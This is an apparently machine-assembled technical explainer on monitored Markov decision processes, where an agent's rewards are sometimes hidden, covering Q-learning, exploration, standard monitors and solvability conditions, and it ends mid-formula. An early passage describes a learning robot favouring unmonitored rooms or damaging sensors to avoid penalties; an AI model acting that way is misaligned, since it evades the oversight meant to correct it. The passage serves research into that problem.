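# Monitored Markov decision processes and exploration when rewards are sometimes hidden

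## Reinforcement learning and the assumption that rewards are always seen

A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, is a mathematical model of a learner that always earns rewards for its actions but sees them only some of the time. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards for its actions. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) introduced the model in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* with the example of a robot doing household chores, whose rewards come from the homeowner and from sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while the owner is out and no sensor covers the room, it sees no reward, even though the owner would have penalized the spill.

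A learning program may treat the absence of a bad score as evidence that spilling water is harmless. Worse, it may come to favour unmonitored rooms, or even damage the sensors, because it never receives bad scores where there is no monitoring. The owner wants a robot that avoids spills whether or not anyone sees them.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a reward follows every action, so it doesn't cover this case. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour (2025) writes that successful trial and error depends on each trial bringing feedback. Feedback can be missing in fairly ordinary circumstances, such as when a supervisor is busy, a sensor breaks, or training ends. Kazemipour's example of the last is a robot arm that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube entirely in simulation and then had to do it on real hardware.

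### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a learner, called the agent, acts on an environment in a series of time steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (say, the robot is beside a dry plant and holding water), takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ determines the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, possibly with some randomness. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent initially knows neither function.

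Its aim is to make the discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 ten steps later. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

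A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's way of behaving, written as the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one needs the action value, or Q-function:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\Big]$$

This is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An action's value can differ greatly from its reward. Filling the watering can earns no reward, but it has a high value because watering the plant comes next. An optimal policy has the highest Q value for every state and action, and at least one exists if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the two functions do not change over time. An agent that knew the optimal values $Q^*$ could act optimally without planning, by taking the action with the largest value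 in each state.

### The Q-learning update, and the step it cannot take

Q-learning is a common way of finding $Q^*$. It begins with arbitrary guesses, often all zero, and corrects one of them after every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\Big(r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)\Big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves from its old value towards the new evidence in the large brackets. That evidence is the reward just received plus the agent's current estimate of the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

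Suppose the robot waters a dry plant and earns a reward of 1. The old value of watering is 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the task ends there, so there is no future value to add. The new value is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0) = 0.5$. Repeating this raises the estimate to 0.75, then 0.875, approaching the true value of 1. Earlier actions gain value too. Suppose filling the can earns a reward of 0 and leads straight to the plant, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Once watering has a value of 0.5, the update for filling the can gives $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.225$. Value spreads backwards from the reward to the actions that led to it, and any error in the reward spreads the same way.

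If the owner is instead out of the house during the first update, the agent still sees its old state, its action and its new state, but in place of the reward it gets ⊥, the symbol for "no reward was shown". The sum becomes $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (⊥ + 0)$, which is undefined because ⊥ is not a number. Yet the reward for watering the plant still counts towards the total that the agent is trying to maximise. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for missing rewards, and the obvious options (using zero, skipping the update, or using an estimate from rewards seen earlier) lead to very different behaviour.

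### Exploration, and what a visit is worth

Q-learning does not specify which action the agent should take while it learns. The agent can exploit by choosing the action with the highest estimated value, or explore by trying another action to improve its estimates. A robot that only exploits can easily get stuck. If its first action gets an estimated value of 0.5 and the estimates for all other actions are still 0, it will never try the others, even if one is worth 5. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, where the agent picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value.

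With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the robot never stops taking random actions. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, set out two conditions for a policy that explores enough and also settles down. It must take every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it must choose greedily, taking the action with the highest value with probability 1. They named such policies "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE.

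One way to meet both conditions is to count visits. If $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, then setting $\varepsilon = c/n(s)$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, makes the policy GLIE. With $c = 0.5$, the chance of a random action falls to half a percent by the hundredth visit. The expected number of random actions over $n$ visits is $c(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$, which grows without limit, so exploration never stops. But it grows so slowly that, with $c = 0.5$, a million visits to a state bring only about seven random actions on average. GLIE constrains a policy only in the limit, so a GLIE policy can still learn extremely slowly.

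Q-learning needs only the first condition for its values to converge, provided its learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. The sum of the rates must be infinite, so that the estimates can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the effect of random noise in the rewards dies out. A rate of one over the number of updates satisfies both requirements. The second condition ensures that the agent's behaviour also becomes optimal.

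Infinite visits are enough in an ordinary MDP because every visit delivers a reward. The argument fails when rewards can be hidden. The robot could water the same plant a thousand times while the owner is away and have an excellent estimate of what watering does to the plant, but no idea of the reward for watering it. Visits and seen rewards therefore need separate counts, and the learning algorithm that Parisi and colleagues prove correct keeps a count that goes up only when a reward is shown. The practical difficulty is raising this second count, since the agent may have to go out of its way to be watched.

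### Tables and neural networks

The Q values described so far are stored in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. The proofs of Singh and colleagues depend on this, and it suits small problems. For example, the first Mon-MDP experiments used a grid of nine cells with four moves, which makes 36 environment state-action pairs.

Tables quickly stop working as problems grow. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study a robot that tends eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid, where each plant is fully dry, partly dry or wet. The plants' positions and dryness alone give more than $10^{15}$ arrangements, and an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), puts the total number of states at more than $10^{18}$. A table of that size would need an impractical amount of memory, and no robot could visit every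 entry once, let alone infinitely often.

The alternative is function approximation, which computes the values from a description of the state, using a formula with far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. The formula is usually a neural network, and the best-known version for Q-learning is the deep Q-network (DQN). Adjusting the parameters to fit one state during training also shifts the outputs for similar states, which is how the network can give sensible values for states the agent has never visited.

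This difference matters when rewards are hidden, because a table entry whose reward the agent has never seen keeps its starting value, while a network produces an estimate for every input, including situations where the agent has never seen a reward. That estimate may be right, for instance if a spill in the unwatched bedroom is as bad as one in the watched kitchen. It may also be badly wrong, and the agent sees no rewards from the bedroom that could correct it.

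### Hidden, sparse and delayed rewards

Hidden rewards differ from sparse rewards, the most similar problem that reinforcement learning has long dealt with. A program learning a board game might receive 0 after every move until the end, then 1 or −1. That makes learning slow, but the program sees every 0 and so knows that the move earned nothing in itself. When a reward is hidden, the program sees only ⊥, and the actual reward might have been 0, 1, or −10.

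When rewards are sparse, the usual remedy is to give the agent an artificial bonus for reaching new or surprising states. In a Mon-MDP, such bonuses may get the robot into more rooms, but they cannot replace the owner's judgement of what it did there. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* that a task can supply an informative, visible reward at nearly every step and still be difficult because a few of its rewards are hidden.

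The spill could also be described as a case of delayed reward, with the penalty arriving when the owner comes home to a wet floor. Parisi and colleagues consider this reading in the paper that introduced Mon-MDPs and argue against it. The penalty would then depend on something the robot did hours earlier, which either breaks the Markov property or requires the state to include a long record of past actions. The robot would also have to work out which of those actions caused the penalty. And the floor may dry before the owner returns, or the robot may spill water only in corners where nobody looks, in which case the penalty never comes. That possibility seems decisive, because a delayed reward is one that the agent eventually sees.

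A third related model is the partially observable MDP, in which the state is hidden and the reward is visible. In a Mon-MDP, the robot always knows where it is and can explore freely, but it doesn't always see the reward for what it does there.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest work on this idea concerns bandits, which are decision problems with no changing state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and ordinarily sees the payoff of the one it picked, but in partial monitoring it sees some other signal, which may or may not reveal the payoff. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, trace the study of partial monitoring to work by Rustichini in 1999 and illustrate it with a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1 and a right one no loss, but the filter gets no feedback in either case.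 "Don't know" incurs a fixed loss $c$, and the filter finds out what the message was only after giving this answer.

The learner is judged by its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed a classification, most of which Bartók and colleagues had worked out by 2014, that sorts all finite games of this kind by how the smallest achievable regret grows with the number of rounds $n$. Regret is zero in trivial games, and it grows like $n^{1/2}$ in easy games, like $n^{2/3}$ in hard games, and in proportion to $n$ in hopeless games. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds would be 1,000 in an easy game, 10,000 in a hard one and a million in a hopeless one. The spam filter is easy if $c$ is at most 1/2 and hard if it is more. Guessing the likelier answer loses at most 1/2 on average, so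 when $c$ is above 1/2, "don't know" is never the best answer in itself, and every look adds to the regret.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, extends bandits with a fee for seeing rewards to problems with states. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see its reward for a fixed fee. Unseen rewards still count. The paper shows that the bandit version is a hard partial monitoring game. In an ordinary bandit, an agent comparing two nearly equal arms loses only the small gap between them each time it pulls the worse one. With a fee, it also loses the full fee each time it looks, however small the gap.

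Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, build on that workshop paper and already write ⊥ for a reward that the agent chose not to see. Their motivating case is a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 trials the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation isn't worth the money, but a standard bandit does not account for the £5,000. They also note that some rewards are never worth observing. For example, if every route passes through a state where the agent has no choice, that state's reward cannot affect which policy is best.

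Active reinforcement learning comes close to describing the household robot, but it assumes that the agent can always see the reward by accepting a fixed penalty. The robot's owner may be out, or a sensor may work only when the robot is near it or has switched it on. The Mon-MDP covers these cases by adding a monitor, a separate process with its own states, actions and rewards, which controls what the agent sees. Parisi and colleagues call it, to the best of their knowledge, the first example of partial monitoring in sequential decision-making. That is fair for the general form, though Krueger and colleagues had already extended the version with a fixed penalty for looking to MDPs.

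According to the preface of Kazemipour's thesis, this research began when Simone Parisi, Matthew Taylor and Michael Bowling observed that realistic agents often have to act to see a reward, which the traditional model overlooks. The 2024 paper that followed defined the Mon-MDP and proved that an agent can learn optimal behaviour under certain conditions. The same year, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling studied how an agent should search for hidden rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) gave the first bound on how much experience such an agent needs, and the first algorithm designed for problems in which some rewards never appear. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) used neural networks instead of tables. Bowling, at the University of Alberta, is an author of all four papers.

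## Specifying the monitor that decides which rewards are seen

Parisi and colleagues define a Mon-MDP as a list of ten components:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}^e, \mathcal{A}^e, P^e, R^e, f^m, \mathcal{S}^m, \mathcal{A}^m, P^m, R^m, \gamma \rangle$$

The superscript $e$ stands for the environment and $m$ for the monitor. The environment's states, actions, transitions and rewards, together with the discount factor $\gamma$, make up a standard MDP. The other five components are the monitor, and they are what someone with a problem of this kind has to write down:

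- $\mathcal{S}^m$, the monitor's states, such as "owner at home" and "owner out".
- $\mathcal{A}^m$, the monitor actions open to the agent, such as "ask for the reward" and "no-op", which means doing nothing.
- $P^m$, the rule by which the monitor's state changes.
- $R^m$, the reward or cost of the monitor's state and action.
- $f^m$, the monitor function, which turns the environment reward into what the agent sees.

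At each step the agent sees both states, which together form the joint state $s_t = (s^e_t, s^m_t)$, and it takes a joint action $a_t = (a^e_t, a^m_t)$. Three things follow:

$$r^e_t \sim R^e(s^e_t, a^e_t), \qquad r^m_t \sim R^m(s^m_t, a^m_t), \qquad \hat r^e_t \sim f^m(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t)$$

Here $r^e_t$ is the environment reward, $r^m_t$ is the monitor reward, and $\hat r^e_t$ is the proxy reward, which is either a number or ⊥. The agent sees $\hat r^e_t$ and $r^m_t$ but never sees $r^e_t$ directly, although the proxy may be an exact copy of it.

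Suppose the household robot spills its water while the owner is out. The environment reward is −10, the monitor reward is 0, and the monitor function replaces the −10 with ⊥. The robot sees (⊥, 0), but its true total reward still drops by 10. If the owner were at home, the robot would see (−10, 0) and its total would drop by the same amount.

Both states then change, according to the joint transition:

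$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P^m(s^m_{t+1} \mid s^m_t, a^m_t, s^e_t, a^e_t)\; P^e(s^e_{t+1} \mid s^e_t, a^e_t)$$

The agent's goal is to choose joint actions that maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,(r^e_t + r^m_t)$$

The proxy reward does not appear in this sum.

Because the task and monitor rewards are added together, the designer has to set them on the same scale. In most of the tests in this literature, each look gives a monitor reward of −0.2 and reaching the goal earns 1, so five looks cancel out one success. Parisi and colleagues leave the sign of the monitor reward open and treat it as a design choice that depends on the behaviour the designer wants.

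Kazemipour and colleagues describe the same object with a shorter tuple, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, r, p, f^m, \gamma \rangle$, in which $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ contain the joint states and actions.

### Why the dependence runs only one way

The monitor's transition rule $P^m$ depends on what happens in the environment, so the robot can come within range of a sensor or switch one on by pushing a button. The environment reward $R^e$ depends only on the environment's state and action. The owner's absence can hide the penalty for a spill but can't reduce it, and the agent can rely on this when it learns.

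Parisi and colleagues argue against merging the monitor into the environment, which would make "kitchen, owner home" and "kitchen, owner out" two states of one ordinary MDP with some rewards missing. In the merged version, spilling water in front of the owner and spilling it alone are unrelated events with unrelated rewards, so the penalty for one is no evidence about the other. An agent could connect the two only through what Parisi and colleagues call a "carefully constructed generalization bias" in how it represents states.

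The nine-cell grid from the first experiments has 36 environment state-action pairs, or 72 joint pairs if the agent can also choose whether to ask for the reward. If the reward could differ across all 72, the agent could never learn the rewards for the 36 pairs in which it doesn't ask. In the Mon-MDP, the environment reward doesn't depend on whether the agent asks, so there are only 36 rewards to learn, and the agent can see each of them by asking.

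A fact belongs to the environment if it changes how good an action is, and to the monitor if it only changes whether the reward is seen. A camera's battery level belongs to the monitor. Whether the owner is asleep may belong to the environment, because vacuuming is worse when someone is sleeping. A fact that affects both goes into the environment state, and the monitor can depend on it through $P^m$.

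Parisi and colleagues give three further reasons for separating the monitor from the environment. The designer can decide whether to tell the agent how the monitor works or let it find out. The agent can plan around the monitor, for instance by trying unfamiliar actions while the owner is home and being cautious otherwise. Either the environment or the monitor can also change while the other stays the same. For example, the robot may get new chores in a house whose sensors it already understands, or move to a similar house with no sensors.

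### The standard monitors

Most experiments use a small stock of monitors. The Ask monitor is short enough to write out in full:

$$\mathcal{S}^m = \{\text{OFF}\}, \qquad \mathcal{A}^m = \{\text{ASK}, \text{NO-OP}\}$$

$$\hat r^e_t = \begin{cases} r^e_t & \text{if } a^m_t = \text{ASK} \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r^m_t = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if } a^m_t = \text{ASK} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

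This monitor has only one state, so no monitor information carries over from one step to the next. The table describes the other monitors in the same terms, following the specifications Parisi and colleagues used to compare exploration methods.

| Monitor | States | Actions | When the agent sees the reward | Monitor reward | Next monitor state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | one | no-op | always | 0 | unchanged |
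| Random | one | no-op | always if it is zero, otherwise with probability 0.5 | 0 | unchanged |
| Ask | one | ask, no-op | when it asks | −0.2 for asking | unchanged |
| Button | on, off | no-op | while the state is on | −0.2 per step while on | flips when the agent pushes the button |
| Experts | 1 to $n$ | 1 to $n$ | when action and state match | −0.2 for a match, +0.001 otherwise | random |
| Level Up | 1 to $n$ | 1 to $n$, no-op | at level $n$ | 0 for no-op, −0.2 otherwise | up one level for a match, same for no-op, back to 1 for a mistake |

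With the Full monitor, the Mon-MDP is just an MDP. It serves as the control condition.

The Random monitor always shows rewards of zero and hides half of the others, so ⊥ means the reward was not zero. An agent that treated ⊥ as zero would always be wrong. Kazemipour and colleagues also use a version called Full-Random, which hides every reward with the same probability, so ⊥ carries no information about the reward.

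The Button monitor's only monitor action is no-op. The agent turns monitoring on and off with an ordinary movement into the button. The monitor's starting state is random, so about half of the episodes begin with monitoring on, which incurs a negative reward.

In the Experts monitor, the state is the number of the one expert who is currently available, and the tests use four experts. The agent can see this number, so once it has learned the rule, it can get feedback whenever it chooses. Until then, the small monitor reward for choosing a wrong expert encourages it to forgo feedback. Names differ between papers. Kazemipour and colleagues call this monitor N-Supporters and use N-Experts for a variant in which a wrong choice carries a penalty of 0.001 and an extra action, asking nobody, carries none.

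The Level Up monitor requires the agent to choose the correct actions in sequence. With three levels, an agent at level 1 must choose action 1 and then action 2, losing 0.2 reward each time, and a mistake sends it back to the start. An agent choosing at random among the four actions gets both right in a row one time in sixteen. At the top level, it can choose no-op and see every reward without a penalty. Both papers print the level-up rule as the maximum of the next level and the top level, but it must be the minimum, because the printed rule would take the agent straight to the top after a single correct action.

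The long version of the founding paper adds two monitors that are closer to real equipment. The first, which Parisi and colleagues call Limited-Time, is on at the start of the episode and stays on with a probability of 80% at each step. Once off, it stays off. This gives five monitored steps on average without a clock in the monitor's state, which a fixed deadline would require because $P^m$ cannot depend on the past. The second, Limited-Use, runs on a battery. Its state records whether it is on and how much charge remains, and the agent can switch it off to save charge for observing rewards later.

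Several of these specifications don't quite fit the definition. $R^m$ is supposed to depend only on the monitor's state and action, but the Button monitor in the exploration paper also gives a penalty of 2 if the episode ends while monitoring is on, and whether the episode is ending depends on the environment. Kazemipour and colleagues drop that penalty, but they test a grid called Bottleneck in which certain cells never show their reward, even when the monitor is on. The monitor function receives only the environment reward and the monitor's state and action. With "on" and "off" as the only monitor states, it cannot distinguish the −10 at one of these cells, which it must hide, from the −10 for running into a snake, which it must show.

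The simplest fix is to let $f^m$ and $R^m$ also depend on the environment's state and action. The goal doesn't change, and an optimal policy still exists because the joint reward is still a function of the joint state and action. Only $R^e$ has to stay independent of the monitor.

The papers also differ by one time step in when the Button monitor's state takes effect. In the long version of the founding paper, the state after the move determines whether the reward is shown, so the agent already sees the reward for the move that pushes the button. The two later papers use the state before the move, as the definition requires.

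### Paid queries, and what the general form adds

The Ask monitor expresses active reinforcement learning as a Mon-MDP. In active reinforcement learning, the setting of Krueger and colleagues, the agent takes a penalty to see its reward. Ask needs one monitor state, two monitor actions and a fixed penalty for asking. N-Experts reduces to Ask when there is a single expert who is always available, because the agent then chooses only whether to ask. Parisi and colleagues regard active reinforcement learning as perhaps the closest framework to theirs. To their knowledge, work in that field considers only yes-or-no requests, constant penalties and perfect answers.

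The general form removes each of these limits. For example, requests can fail. Kazemipour and colleagues have the monitor show the reward only with probability $\rho$, even when the agent has done everything right, and they set $\rho$ as low as 5%. Failed requests also incur the penalty for asking. At 5%, the agent needs 20 requests on average to see one reward, for a total penalty of 4, which is four times the reward for reaching the goal.

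An action can also affect the monitor for many steps. Asking to see a reward affects only the current step, but pushing a button, draining a battery or reaching a higher level changes which rewards the agent will see later. The agent therefore has to plan how it will observe rewards. To learn the reward at the far end of a corridor, for example, it may have to switch on the monitor at the near end and take a penalty on every step along the way.

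Some monitors have no separate request action. Under the Button monitor, the agent makes the request by moving in the environment. Under Limited-Time, the agent has no control over the monitor and can only try the most useful actions early in the episode.

The definition allows the monitor to show a false number, such as a reward clipped to the range −1 to 1, but the learning guarantees in this literature depend on a truthful monitor.

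### Why the best policy never pays to look

Parisi and colleagues note that the optimal policy in all of their test problems does not need monitoring, although an agent that never monitors cannot learn what that policy is. This is because they define the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of $r^e + r^m$, which does not include $f^m$. It is therefore the policy an agent would follow if it already knew every reward.

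With the Ask monitor, no optimal policy ever asks in a state that it visits. If a policy does ask, replacing every "ask" with "no-op" leaves the robot's movements and environment rewards unchanged, because $P^e$ does not depend on the monitor. The new policy is better because it avoids losing 0.2 reward each time the original would have asked.

The button complicates the problem because monitoring may already be on. In the exploration paper, collecting the large coin with the monitor on gives an environment reward of 1 and a monitor reward of −2. The optimal policy therefore goes to the button first to switch monitoring off. This detour would be pointless if only the environment rewards counted. Parisi and colleagues call a solvable Mon-MDP invariant if some policy is best both for the total reward and for the environment rewards alone. The Ask problems are invariant and the Button problems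 are not. They note that reward shaping, in which a designer alters the rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy, is a special case of an invariant Mon-MDP in which the monitor has a single state and a single action, and $f^m$ returns the altered reward.

None of this holds for monitors in general. If the designer made $r^m$ positive while monitoring is on, the best policy might well seek out the camera. In the test problems, however, information is valuable only while the agent is still learning.

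The fees for that learning can be large. On the nine-cell grid, seeing all 36 environment rewards once takes $36 \times 0.2 = 7.2$ in fees, more than the agent earns from seven successful trips to the goal. If each request succeeded only 5% of the time, the expected total would be 144. If the rewards were noisy, the agent would also have to observe the reward for each state-action pair repeatedly.

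Those fees are mostly absent from the published performance curves. Parisi and colleagues and Kazemipour and colleagues pause learning at intervals and score the agent's current best policy without exploration. An algorithm can therefore look at rewards thousands of times in training without lowering its score, as long as it does not look during scoring. This is a reasonable way to measure how many steps an algorithm needs, but it would be a poor guide when looking costs real money, as with the doctor's evaluations at £5,000 each in Schulze and Evans's example. Regret, the standard measure in partial monitoring, includes the fee for every look.

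### Relatives of the framework

In their exploration paper, Parisi and colleagues list partial monitoring among the areas the Mon-MDP framework covers, which slightly overstates its scope. In partial monitoring, an action can reveal what other actions would have earned. The spam filter that answers "don't know" finds out what the message was, and so learns the loss of both guesses it didn't make. In a Mon-MDP, the agent sees at most the reward for the action it has just taken, so the filter would have to guess, bear the loss if it was wrong, and also pay a fee to see the result.

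A person can act as the monitor, but Parisi and colleagues say that work on learning with a human in the loop typically falls into two groups. Either the environment gives no reward and all guidance comes from the human, or the agent always sees the environment reward and the human adds advice. Neither group includes a reward that always exists but is only sometimes visible. Kazemipour and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they say the agent sees the reward either always or never.

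Whether a problem counts as a Mon-MDP depends a good deal on what one treats as the reward. If the human's judgement is the reward, then a person who rates a tenth of the agent's behaviour also has a judgement of the rest, which the agent doesn't see. This situation is a Mon-MDP with a Full-Random monitor and $\rho = 0.1$. The framework adds a way to describe when the person looks and how the agent can influence that.

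Unlike a person, the monitor has no goals. Parisi and colleagues contrast this with Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics in which one party decides what another gets to see, for its own benefit. In a Mon-MDP, the agent is the only decision-maker and the monitor is a fixed process. An owner who pretends to be out to test the robot would fit the model only if the pretence followed a fixed rule.

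### The objection that this is a partially observable MDP

One could treat a Mon-MDP as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent has to infer a hidden state, so a reader may ask why Mon-MDPs are necessary. The hidden part of the state would be the unknown reward function, a complete table of rewards that is fixed before the first step and never changes. Each visible reward would then give the agent information about the table.

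The objection is mathematically correct, but the resulting problem has a different solution. Suppose there is a single state in which the robot can either rest, which earns 0, or use a new cleaning product, which earns either +1 every time or −1 every time. These two possibilities are equally likely. Asking carries a penalty of 0.2, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

In the POMDP, the best plan is to use the product once and ask. The expected reward on that first step is 0, minus the fee of 0.2. Half of the time the product turns out to be good, and the robot uses it from then on without asking, which is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. The plan is therefore worth $-0.2 + 0.5 \times 9 = 4.3$. The optimal policy of the Mon-MDP is to use the product forever if it is good (worth 10) and to rest forever if it is bad (worth 0), which averages to 5. The gap of 0.7 is what the robot loses by having to find out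 whether the product is good. It consists of the fee of 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.5 from the even chance that the first use gives a reward of $-1$. The optimal value of the POMDP includes this loss, and its optimal policy asks, whereas in the Mon-MDP the loss occurs only during learning and the optimal policy never asks.

The POMDP's answer is better for someone who cares about total reward, but it depends on a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible reward table before the agent has seen anything. It is also very hard to compute. If each of the 36 rewards on the small grid could take only three values, there would be about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ possible tables. Parisi and colleagues observe that explicitly tracking such beliefs can be intractable even in small problems. The Mon-MDP needs no prior, and its joint process is an ordinary MDP, so a method like Q-learning still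 applies once there is a rule for handling ⊥.

In the founding paper, Parisi and colleagues answer a slightly different form of the objection by distinguishing a hidden state from a hidden reward. Their case for a separate monitor also bears on the form considered here. A modeller could add to a POMDP the rule that a spill is equally bad whether or not the owner is home, but a Mon-MDP includes that rule by definition.

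Parisi and colleagues also mention a "Mon-POMDP", which combines the two models so that both states and rewards may be hidden. Some realistic monitors need it, because the Mon-MDP assumes that the agent can see the monitor's state. If a sensor occasionally drops readings, each independently of the others, a probability $\rho$ below 1 describes it well. But if it breaks without any warning light and stays broken for days, the monitor's state is hidden, and the agent's only clue is a long run of ⊥.

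## Checking whether the best behaviour can be learned at all

Every Mon-MDP has an optimal policy, since its joint process is an ordinary MDP, but the agent may not be able to find it. If the owner never enters the bedroom and no sensor covers it, the robot gets no evidence of the best way to behave there. It helps to know this before training, because more training can't reveal a reward that the monitor never shows.

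### Three conditions that guarantee success

Parisi and colleagues give three properties of a well-behaved Mon-MDP:

1. The agent can get from any joint state to any other, so an agent that explores forever visits all of them infinitely often.
2. For every environment state and action, an agent that explores forever will see the reward.
3. The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true environment reward or ⊥.

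They prove that a single algorithm converges to an optimal policy in every Mon-MDP that has these properties and finitely many states and actions. The algorithm is a form of Q-learning that replaces a missing reward with the average of the rewards it has seen for the same state and action. It matters that one algorithm works for the whole class. As Parisi and colleagues note in the long version of the paper, a trivial algorithm can solve any particular Mon-MDP by starting with a policy that happens to be optimal and never changing it.

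As Kazemipour and colleagues state it, the second property only requires that, for each environment state and action, there is at least one monitor state and action under which the agent keeps seeing the reward, however long it continues. The Ask monitor has this property even though it shows nothing when the robot doesn't ask.

Each property rules out a different kind of failure. The first property fails in the following example. A robot can either scrub the floor or rest, and a camera shows it every reward. At each step there is a 20% chance that the camera breaks for good, and nobody ever restarts the robot, so it can't get back to the joint states in which the camera works. Resting earns 0. Scrubbing earns +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so it is better on average, at 0.2. But if the robot sees five scrubbing rewards before the camera breaks, there is a 32% chance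 that their average is negative, and the robot will then rest forever. Even after 101 sightings the chance would be about 2%. Kazemipour's thesis points out that, in general, finitely many sightings are not enough to find an optimal policy with certainty. This applies to noisy rewards, since one sighting would be enough if scrubbing always earned the same amount. Restarts solve the problem. If the robot's work comes in episodes and the camera is working at the start of each one, as in the Limited-Time monitor, the robot can collect as many sightings as it needs.

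Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the failure of the second property with an agent that can go LEFT, UP or RIGHT. RIGHT leads to a snake and UP leads to some gold bars. LEFT leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never observe which. If the rewards were those of their Bottleneck grid (−10 for a snake, 0.1 for the gold and 1 for the treasure), the agent could go LEFT a million times and still not know whether it was making the best choice or the worst.

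The founding paper gives an example where the third property fails. The example has three places in a row, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B earns −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C earns +1 and −1, for a total of 0, so going back and forth between B and C is the best policy if the discount factor is high enough. If the monitor clips every reward to the range −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning, the agent observes one −1 and one +1 on both trips. It therefore estimates that they are equally good, and repeating the trips only reinforces this error.

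Parisi and colleagues say that these conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. For example, a monitor that doubled every reward would break the third condition, yet the best policy would look the same to the agent as long as the monitor rewards were all zero. If asking carried a penalty, the doubling would make that penalty look too small relative to the task rewards. They suggest that an agent could cope with weaker conditions by holding a belief about the reward (a probability for each possible value). The second condition is also stricter than necessary, since some rewards make no difference to the best policy.

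### Reward functions that no experience can tell apart

To decide which hidden rewards matter, one first has to describe exactly what the agent can't find out. Parisi and colleagues do this in an appendix to the long version. A trajectory $\tau$ is a finite record of everything the agent observes: joint states, joint actions, proxy rewards and monitor rewards. Two Mon-MDPs $M_1$ and $M_2$ are indistinguishable if

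$$P(\tau \mid M_1, \pi) = P(\tau \mid M_2, \pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every trajectory } \tau.$$

Two Mon-MDPs are indistinguishable if, whatever the agent does, each possible record is equally likely in both. Indistinguishability sorts Mon-MDPs into groups, and $[M]$ is the group that contains $M$. In one of their grids, the top middle cell never shows its reward and every other cell always does. The versions in which that cell is worth −1, 0 and 1 all belong to the same group, because the agent sees ⊥ there in each.

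The definition depends on which Mon-MDPs are compared. Parisi and colleagues compare all Mon-MDPs that share the same joint states, joint actions, transitions and monitor rewards, so the monitor function can vary. Taken literally, this is too broad. Suppose a truthful monitor shows every reward. A second Mon-MDP in which every true reward has the opposite sign, and whose monitor flips the sign back before showing it, produces the same records. The best policies in one may be the worst in the other, so almost no problem could count as learnable. Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this by requiring a truthful monitor and comparing only Mon-MDPs that differ in the environment reward. $[M]$ then amounts to the set of reward functions that fit everything the agent could ever observe.

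Fixing the monitor function means that ⊥ can be evidence about the reward. For example, if a robot's owner comments only on mistakes, an action that never gets a comment can't have a negative reward, so reward functions that penalise it are outside the group. The robot can only draw this conclusion if it knows the owner's habit. Otherwise, silence could equally mean that the owner isn't looking.

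### Solvable and unsolvable problems

Parisi and colleagues call a Mon-MDP solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every member of its group. If $\Pi^*_{M'}$ is the set of optimal policies for $M'$, the condition is

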